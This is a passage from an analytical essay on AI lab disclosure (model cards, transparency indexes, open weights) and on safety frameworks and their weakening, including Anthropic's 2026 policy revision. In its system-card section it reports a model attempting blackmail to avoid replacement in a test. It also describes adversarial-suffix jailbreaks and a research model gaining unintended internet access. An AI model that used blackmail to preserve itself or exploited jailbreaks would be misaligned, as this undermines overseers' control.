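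Passing one of these tests doesn't mean a model would pass the other. A model can treat Democrats and Republicans fairly and still rank one applicant below another because of a name. The federal government, the largest customer in the United States, now backs the political test, and an agency can refuse to buy a model that fails it. Labs report the older tests mostly because they once said they would, and some are already reporting them less.

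## Whether disclosure lasts when it becomes costly

Critics also asked for the system cards in which labs report their bias tests. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at universities and technology companies proposed that anyone who releases a dataset or a model should publish a standard document describing it. Companies had little to lose by agreeing, because models earned little money then and hardly anyone was suing over the data. Today, details of how a lab trained its model can help a competitor or a copyright lawyer, and labs have become more selective about what they publish.

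### From model cards to system cards

Timnit Gebru, who had worked on *Gender Shades*, and six colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet listing its characteristics and recommended uses. Anyone who assembled a dataset would explain why they made it, what it contained, how they collected and cleaned it, whether the people in it had consented, and what it should not be used for.

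*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and seven others, most of them then at Google, applied the same idea to trained models. A card was supposed to be short, and its most important part was a set of test results for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, much like the results in *Gender Shades*. For a model that detects smiles in photographs, the paper gave separate error rates for groups such as older men and younger women. Mitchell and her co-authors accepted that companies might be unable to describe their training data in full, and asked for at least a rough account of how it was distributed across groups.

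OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and a table showing how much of the training data came from each source. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the model's size, the hardware, the training method and how it built the dataset. But the report also included a long system card on the model's risks, which OpenAI described in more detail than it had for GPT-3.

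Other leading labs' cards have developed similarly. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, is well over a hundred pages long, and its omissions are fairly typical.

| What the 2018–2019 proposals asked for | What a leading lab's card now contains |
|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model, such as its type and version | Name and release date, but usually no size or architecture |
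| Where the training data came from and how it was collected | A short passage naming broad kinds of source |
| Intended uses and uses to avoid | Little, since companies put this in separate usage policies |
| Results for each group of people and for combinations of groups | A few general bias tests, such as BBQ |
| The data used for testing, and why | Names and descriptions of tests, often without the means to rerun them |
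| Ethical considerations and caveats | Long sections on risks and safeguards |
| *Not requested* | Tests of whether the model could help with weapons or hacking, deceive its users or resist correction |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies' disclosures about their main models. Six of the companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, though many of them publish a model card or technical report.

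The additions have substance, and some have embarrassed the labs. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model had often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario where it was about to be replaced. Newspapers around the world covered the result, as Anthropic could have guessed, and a company that used its cards only for advertising would have left it out.

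Labs have kept publishing some results that make them look bad, but they have mostly stopped publishing facts that a rival could copy or a plaintiff could use. The pessimists, who predicted that the document would survive but lose its awkward contents, were about half right. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books, and any lab that now lists its training sources helps future plaintiffs. AI safety researchers got whole chapters on the dangers they worry about, while the ethics scholars who invented the format lost much of what they had asked for.

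### Late cards, missing cards and agents

A model card is most useful before people start relying on the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model internally, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But anyone could already use the model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the delay led British lawmakers to question Google about its public commitments to release such documents.

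OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. xAI released Grok 4 that July but did not publish a card until August. Before then, an adviser to the company said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4.

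Google's and OpenAI's explanations resemble IBM's defence of its British contract, which was that it had given up only "general purpose" face recognition. Each company decided for itself what the limiting term meant. Exempting minor updates from a full card may be reasonable, since a team that has to write a hundred pages for every small change will write them badly. But outsiders can't know when a card is missing unless somebody other than the lab defines "minor".

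Many products now also depend on more than the model described in a system card. An agent is a program that lets a model act for a user, such as by clicking through websites or running code, and its behavior depends partly on its tools, its memory and the limits its developer sets. The AI Agent Index, led by Leon Staufer at Cambridge, examined what developers had published about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 25 of the 30 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no published results from outside testers. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. Web-browsing agents, which are among the most autonomous, had the largest share of safety information missing, at 64%.

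Staufer complained that developers often "tick the AI safety box" with information about the underlying model, and disclose little about the safety of the agent built on it. This is close to means–ends decoupling, because a lab can faithfully publish a card for every model while its customers use something the card does not cover. The 25 agents may still have been tested, since a developer can test an agent without publishing the results. Almost all the agents outside China also run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, whose makers publish safety results for the models. But an employer choosing an agent to screen job applicants can't rely on unpublished tests.

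### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators. "Upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. "Model" indicators cover its properties, risks and release, and "downstream" indicators cover who uses it and under what rules. Companies get a point for disclosing enough about a practice, even if the practice is bad.

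Two researchers score every indicator separately and settle their disagreements by discussion. In 2025 they initially agreed on 89% of the scores. The companies then see their scores and can contest them or disclose more. In 2025 they clarified or changed an average of 19 disclosures each, which raised their scores by almost ten points. So the Index partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering the researchers.

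The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, scored ten companies on information that researchers could find in public, and the companies averaged 37 points. For the second, in May 2024, the researchers asked companies to write their own reports, and the fourteen developers that did so averaged 58. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that each developer had disclosed information that was not previously public on an average of 16.6 indicators.

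All eight developers scored in both years improved on the same indicators, by 19 points on average, though OpenAI gained only one point. This is good evidence that scoring companies can make them disclose more, just as environmental ratings made poorly rated polluters cut their emissions. But some of the gains came from easy disclosures. Several companies earned points by explaining that they did not use human labour to create training data.

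### How much of the 2025 fall is real

In December 2025 the average dropped to 40.69. Wan and colleagues describe this as a decline in transparency, but they had also changed the test and many of the companies it covered. Fifty-five of the indicators were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and only nine stayed the same. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

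Much of the fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. Five developers that averaged about 63 in the 2024 edition were no longer included, and the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22. Nine companies were scored in both years and can be compared directly.

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IBM** | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
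| **Writer** | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| **AI21 Labs** | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| **Anthropic** | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| **Google** | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| **Amazon** | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| **OpenAI** | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| **Meta** | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| **Mistral** | Not scored | 55 | 18 |

These nine averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six points instead of seventeen. IBM's score rose, which offset part of the decline, while the other eight fell by about 11 points on average. The six companies scored in every edition averaged about 36, then 54, then 43. They lost much of their gain but still finished above their first average, on a test that had become harder.

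Even the falls in individual companies' scores need careful interpretation. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves, and reports prepared that way tended to score much lower. Mistral had also replaced a downloadable flagship model with a closed one. Meta's fall is harder to explain by a change in method, because it wrote its own report in both years and its score still halved.

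The most convincing evidence of a real decline is that companies stopped publishing facts they had published before. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, previously identified as Microsoft Azure. Meta had once said how many chips it used for training, but later gave only their type and the total hours of use. It also listed the kinds of behaviour Llama 2 should avoid, but published no such list for Llama 4.

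Companies did at least explain more often why they withheld information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic's entry said that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected the company's competitive position. Google argued that publishing details of its training data could help people tamper with the data, and that figures on computing power could help rivals reconstruct its methods. These reasons are plausible for some details but less convincing for energy use, for which Google instead cited the lack of a reporting standard, or for a computing provider whose name OpenAI had already published.

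Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it was not really an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this sort of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, but the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

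### Who keeps disclosing

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs scored far above everyone else in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for disclosure than ordinary consumers do, because a company that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, similarly notes that an institution adopting a model without adequate documentation has to assess the risks itself. This supports the view that an important customer can keep disclosure going. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses, and it scored only 39.

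Secrets may also be worth less to IBM and Writer. IBM put the total cost of its small Granite 3 model at $10 million, and Writer gave a figure of $7 million to $8 million. A lab that has spent far more on a frontier model has more to lose if a rival learns how it was built. IBM scored 95, so a company can describe its data, energy use and costs and stay in business, but OpenAI might lose more by doing so.

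Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the Index covered, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues think large companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but see little reason to reach the top. If so, the "race to the top" that Anthropic's leaders describe may stop well short of the top. Rated companies seem to watch their peers, as the polluting manufacturers did, but they can all settle at a similar level.

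Public scoring still led to some disclosure about model security. Sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House that included protecting their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues credit the Index with prompting some of the disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure a trend precisely. A company can describe its protections in general terms without helping anyone get past them, and having them makes it look good.

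Training data will be a harder test. The Index found it the most persistently hidden subject in all three editions, and only IBM said where its licensed data came from. The EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and penalties were due to start in August 2026. Wan and colleagues expected this requirement to raise scores in the next edition. As of early December 2026, the 2025 edition was still the latest, so the Index did not yet show whether scores had risen.

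### What open weights disclose

Some companies respond to demands for transparency by letting people download the model's weights. Outsiders can then run the model on their own computers, modify it and examine its internal workings. If the hiring assistant ran on an open-weight model, the auditor could submit a million matched CVs without the lab's permission, and could look inside the model for whatever made it respond to an applicant's name.

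The auditor still couldn't find out what the model had learned from. Developers usually keep back the training data, much of the code and the training records, and they may never say what safety tests they ran. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The European Open Source AI Index criticizes Meta for marketing its Llama models as "open source" when very little besides the weights is open. A Swiss public consortium has released a model with its weights, data and training code, so it is possible to publish the missing parts.

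Critics call this open-washing. The word "open" came from a movement that wanted programmers to be free to study, change and share software, and AI companies have adopted the word while granting only some of those freedoms. *Open (For Business)* (2023), by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, makes the broadest version of the criticism. It argues that even a fully open model would do little to spread power, because a few companies control the computing power, data and labour needed to train and run large models. Those companies also benefit when outside developers improve their models for free and build products around their tools. Calling a model open gives a company a useful argument for lighter regulation as well.

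The main reply is that open weights allow research that no company controls. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of odd-looking text that made chatbots answer requests they were trained to refuse. The same strings often worked on closed products such as ChatGPT, whose makers had not invited the test. Researchers who run a model on their own machines also avoid the risk that a lab will close their account or change the model halfway through a study.

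This reply addresses the complaint about access better than the one about power. Zou's team did not need its own data centre to find the flaw, but it did depend on a company paying to train a capable model and choosing to release it. Open weights also do not replace other disclosures. Among open developers in the 2025 Index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged about 30.

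Chinese developers now release many of the most widely used open models, and they publish very few safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 releases, and only nine of these had the result available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

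The 3.6% figure is hard to compare with anything. It counts minor variants and flagship models equally, covers years when few companies anywhere published such tests, and has no equivalent for American companies. Chinese companies may also have tested their models privately. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a Chinese research institute inviting companies to register for assessments. Still, users of the 813 releases have to do the testing themselves. Open weights make that possible, but few users have the skill or the time.

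Companies can also change their minds about releasing weights. Baidu used to keep its models closed but has since opened some flagships, while Mistral, which had released open flagships, kept its 2025 one closed. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer under what Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, calls a "permissive" open-source licence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that everyone else would be worse off if a few companies, institutions or governments controlled the most advanced AI.

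Muse Glimmer can run on a personal computer, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026) notes that it is much smaller than rivals' leading models, so Meta gives up relatively little by releasing it. Meta said that more open models would follow, but releasing the weights of its strongest model would be better evidence that it means what Zuckerberg wrote. Mozilla's September 2026 chart of leading models already had a separate label for weights "promised, not shipped".

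A company cannot take back model weights once people have copied them, which gives weights one advantage over a system card. Researchers can keep studying Mistral 7B whatever Mistral publishes next. But the model is from 2023, and they can't learn from its weights what has changed in the closed models people use now.

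## Whether safety promises hold when they would delay a release

A lab that holds back a finished model can lose customers and its lead over competitors, whereas a longer system card takes only some staff time and perhaps gives away a secret. A promise to delay a release is therefore a much harder test of whether the lab has absorbed its critics' demands. Since 2023 the leading labs have made such promises in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

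### From METR to Seoul

In 2023, the evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that labs commit in advance to having safeguard Y in place if a model can do X, and to waiting if Y isn't ready. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, helped develop the idea. People who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could all accept it, because the commitment wouldn't delay a lab unless a model could do X.

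Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks too, and four more joined later. They also promised to define the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Mistral was among the signatories that still had none.

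### How a framework is meant to stop a release

A lab that fears its next model could help someone make a biological weapon first sets a capability threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy set the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons, and OpenAI's threshold was similar.

The lab then runs tests to try to draw out everything the model can do, often on a version without the usual training to refuse, since refusals would hide some of its abilities. Testers also leave a margin below the threshold, because people find ways to get more out of a model after its release, and they repeat the tests at set intervals.

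If the model comes too close to the threshold, the framework specifies the safeguards it needs. For biological weapons, these are mainly classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and replies, and security strong enough to stop thieves from taking the model's weights and running it without the classifiers. If the safeguards aren't ready, the lab delays the release. If the model would be dangerous even inside the company, for instance because a hostile state might steal it, the lab stops training.

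These promises depend on someone, usually a lab employee, being willing to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. But it counted only whether a condition existed, and a condition can be as weak as a statement that the company "may consider" a pause.

Anthropic's page of policy updates lists some small breaches from the company's first year under its policy (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company addressed the lateness partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. That may well be right, but the change also shows how easily a company that writes its own rules can resolve a breach by changing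 them.

### Two attempts to score the promises

The White House obtained an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on about 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

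The sixteen companies averaged 53%, from 83% for OpenAI down to 13% for Apple. They did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one passage, but only the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them make no audio or image models and passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether a company had changed anything because of its promise. None of the eight commitments stated when a company had to hold a model back, so even a perfect score would be weak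 evidence that a company would delay a release.

Safety frameworks address delay. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54%.

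The benchmark is deliberately demanding, since aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, so a lab could get a good mark for a threshold set too high to catch anything, or a poor one for careful work it never wrote down. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the Emirati company G42's framework, which came third.

The study's comparison of old and new versions of the companies' safety policies is more useful for judging promises. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" throughout. Its draft set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and the final version in August no longer included them. Google DeepMind's third version allowed the company to justify a release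 by arguing that it added little to the risk from competitors' models. Neither company explained its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or had become less willing to keep its commitments.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version on 24 February 2026 and explained why. The most important change was the removal of the promise to pause. Anthropic had described the previous version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

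Most of the demanding measures, including security good enough to stop most hostile states from stealing a model's weights, are now in the second group. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards and promised to maintain or improve them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, concludes that the company weakened its future commitments without lowering any current protection.

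Anthropic mainly argues that one careful lab cannot make the world safe by stopping. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

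The old policy also gave the company a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger an enormous expense or a halt. The timing of the policy change gives grounds for this worry. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Staff had been discussing a rewrite of this kind since at least January 2025, so the company did not invent it to get one model released. But it removed the threshold while it was struggling to show that its models were below it.

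Anthropic replaced the pause with three things. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals such as better methods of attacking its own safeguards and a central record of all critical AI development. The company calls these "public goals" rather than hard commitments, and assesses its own progress. By April it had reported achieving two, one of which was to launch, but not necessarily complete, some ambitious security research projects.

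The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, the report must assess the overall risk and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. It must cover models that only staff use if these pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because competitors' models are just as dangerous, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. So Anthropic could now report that its own model is dangerous and release the model anyway. That would have been very awkward under the old policy, though readers of the new report would at least know about the danger.

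The third addition is external review, which the policy requires only under narrow conditions. The report must cover a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, and Anthropic must have redacted so much that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust decide whether a report meets those conditions. The terms of a review are fairly good. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, they see a nearly complete report, and they can publish their disagreements. But they review a report, whereas embedded evaluators have continuing access to a lab's systems or staff. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewer, which makes reviews somewhat less dependent on management.

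An appendix still contains some promises to delay. If Anthropic has a model of that very high capability, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic cannot. In the first case Anthropic has enough of a lead to delay, and in the second its competitors have already taken on the burden of strong safeguards. The appendix does not require a delay when several reckless competitors are close behind, which is the situation Anthropic thinks it is in.

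### What the old policy had achieved

For the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, the first two versions did work as the "forcing function" that Anthropic had wanted. Anthropic credits them with pushing it to build these classifiers. It activated the classifiers, along with stronger security, in May 2025, before it was sure that its models had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time that year and led the later rewrite, says that many departments had to cooperate. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the product, customers complained when the classifiers blocked harmless requests, and somebody had to rule on each request for an exemption.

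This is good evidence that safety promises bind, though most of it comes from people at Anthropic. The policy changed the product before the law required it. But on 14 May 2025, in the same month it had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from the thieves it had to stop. The company argued that would-be terrorists were much more likely to trick a public chatbot than to recruit one of its engineers. That is plausible, but a reader of the earlier policy would have expected more protection than the company delivered.

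Anthropic says that it met the ASL-3 standard "at reasonable costs", but doubts that it could do the same for the next levels. RAND, a research organisation, judged the highest level of security for model weights currently impossible in a report that Anthropic cites. The old policy therefore held while its requirements were manageable, and Anthropic rewrote it before they became too demanding.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

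Karnofsky essentially answers that nobody should have read the policy as a promise to pause even if other labs did not. Karnofsky says the aim in 2023 was to make labs work harder on safeguards and to test rules that governments could later adopt. METR's original proposal allowed for escape clauses in case less careful developers raced ahead. Karnofsky regrets that Anthropic's first policy gave the impression of a firmer commitment, and thinks rigid commitments are risky when nobody knows enough to choose them well. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and so has a large personal stake in the company's success, though the argument does not depend on that.

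*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long critical essay by thezvi, collects evidence that Anthropic employees presented the policy as a binding commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure and has long followed the labs, reports that employees described it on more than a dozen occasions as binding the company to the mast. When a critic complained publicly that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the policy's statement that "we commit to pause". Hubinger now says that his comment was about where the lines were, and did not mean that the company could never move them.

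The policy's text supports Habryka more than Karnofsky, but not completely, because the promise was already conditional by late 2024. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a broader exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund point out that it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic made the case to the US government for regulation. Anthropic never announced that it was using this exception, and rewrote the policy instead.

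Headlines overstated the disagreement between Habryka and Karnofsky. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for making the promise. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, concedes that staff and much of the original text made the commitments sound far firmer than they turned out to be, and that this deserves criticism.

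It seems fair to say that Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense, because people reasonably relied on it and the company withdrew it when keeping it looked likely to hurt. Anthropic did not release a model in open defiance of the policy, and announcing the change beforehand was better than quietly ignoring the rule at launch. But if a company can revise a commitment whenever keeping it becomes harder, critics get much less assurance than the word "commitment" suggests.

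The promise's effect on other people while it was in force matters more for the pessimists' case. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argues that Anthropic and its staff used the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. If he is right, the promise reassured people but did not last. Thomas accepts that the policy played some part in recruitment, but says the intention was to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work. Both accounts could be true, and nobody has measured how many legislators became less worried because labs had frameworks.

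Williams and Freund were rather negative about the revision at first but became more positive as they studied it, particularly because they think the Roadmap and Risk Reports make the company more transparent. They had thought a pause unlikely anyway, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. But they also see a loss, because a lab that stopped would send a costly and therefore believable signal that the danger was serious, and a report that describes the danger while the product stays on sale will not have the same effect. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone today, it would only look alarmist and help its competitors raise money.

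### Four labs, not one

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers complained that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had changed their frameworks before Anthropic did. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself room to adjust its safeguards in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind made a similar change later that year. Meta's framework still included a commitment in 2025 to stop development if the company could not reduce a critical risk. Meta published its replacement in April 2026, two months after Anthropic's revision.

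OpenAI's version allows the company to lower its requirements only if it publicly acknowledges doing so, does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than a general permission to match the competition, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

The institute that assigned the grades also campaigns for strong limits on advanced AI. Several of the seven reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. One of the Index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The institute's advocacy is a reason to treat the grades with caution, including Anthropic's C+, the highest of the nine. It matters much less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can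 check by comparing the old frameworks with the new ones.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had voiced support too. The Future of Life Institute observes that each would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The labs had moved from promises they could keep on their own to support for a pause that depended on other companies.

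### Stopping after something goes wrong

OpenAI then paused some of its training twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what the company changed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company has begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

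Pauses at a leading lab are evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, but they are weaker evidence that labs keep their safety promises. An incident set off each pause, whereas a framework is supposed to stop a lab because of a test result, before anything has gone wrong. The new rules also came after the incident that showed they were needed. Safety has usually improved this way in other industries, but the frameworks were meant to prevent incidents from having to come first. OpenAI may have reacted quickly because years of work on its framework had given it the staff and habits to do so, but there is not enough public evidence to tell.

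The pauses were also short, and they interrupted training and testing. Eleven days of idle research is expensive for a company of OpenAI's size, but holding back a finished product while a competitor sells one is a different sacrifice.

Anthropic came closer to making that sacrifice in the spring of 2026, just after dropping its pause pledge. It restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. The public got a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, only in June. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. Hacking had never been one of its formal thresholds, and the February version no longer mentioned it. Anthropic seems to have acted out of fear of what the model could already do, and perhaps also of being blamed for it.

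Days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it. The department cited national security and used its powers over exports, which come from a law that was not written for AI safety. Anthropic was selling a later version of Fable by November.

### What the law kept

AI safety laws have incorporated the labs' frameworks. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign.

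| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duty** | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Give regulators a framework, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| **Who sets the thresholds** | The developer | The developer | The developer, but they must be measurable |
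| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

California's law makes a safety framework more binding than a voluntary promise. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so ignoring it becomes an offence. But the state lets it choose its own thresholds, since the framework must describe those "used by the large frontier developer". The developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under that rule, xAI could no longer change "would" to "may" without giving a reason. The law allows changes like Anthropic's February revision, which came with a long public explanation.

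Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary, but not the separate Frontier Compliance Framework it had already written to meet its legal duties. A lab can therefore keep its most ambitious promises in a document that no regulator enforces and include only commitments it is sure it can meet in the legally binding one.

New York came closer than California to setting a limit on risk in law. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes before signing, and the final law drops that ban and closely follows California's wording. In both states, a developer can comply by setting a high threshold for unacceptable risk and staying below it.

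The European code goes further, requiring signatories to define risk levels in measurable terms, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, and to go ahead only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. Companies make that judgement first, but the European Commission can ask for information, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Of the three, only the EU's rules let an official overrule a developer's view that a model is safe enough to release.

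Little of this has been tested through enforcement. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin only in August 2026, and no public fine under California's SB 53 has established what counts as a violation, which Stelling and colleagues describe as legally unclear. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's safety framework required for models that capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. A court would have to interpret that wording, which OpenAI can change.

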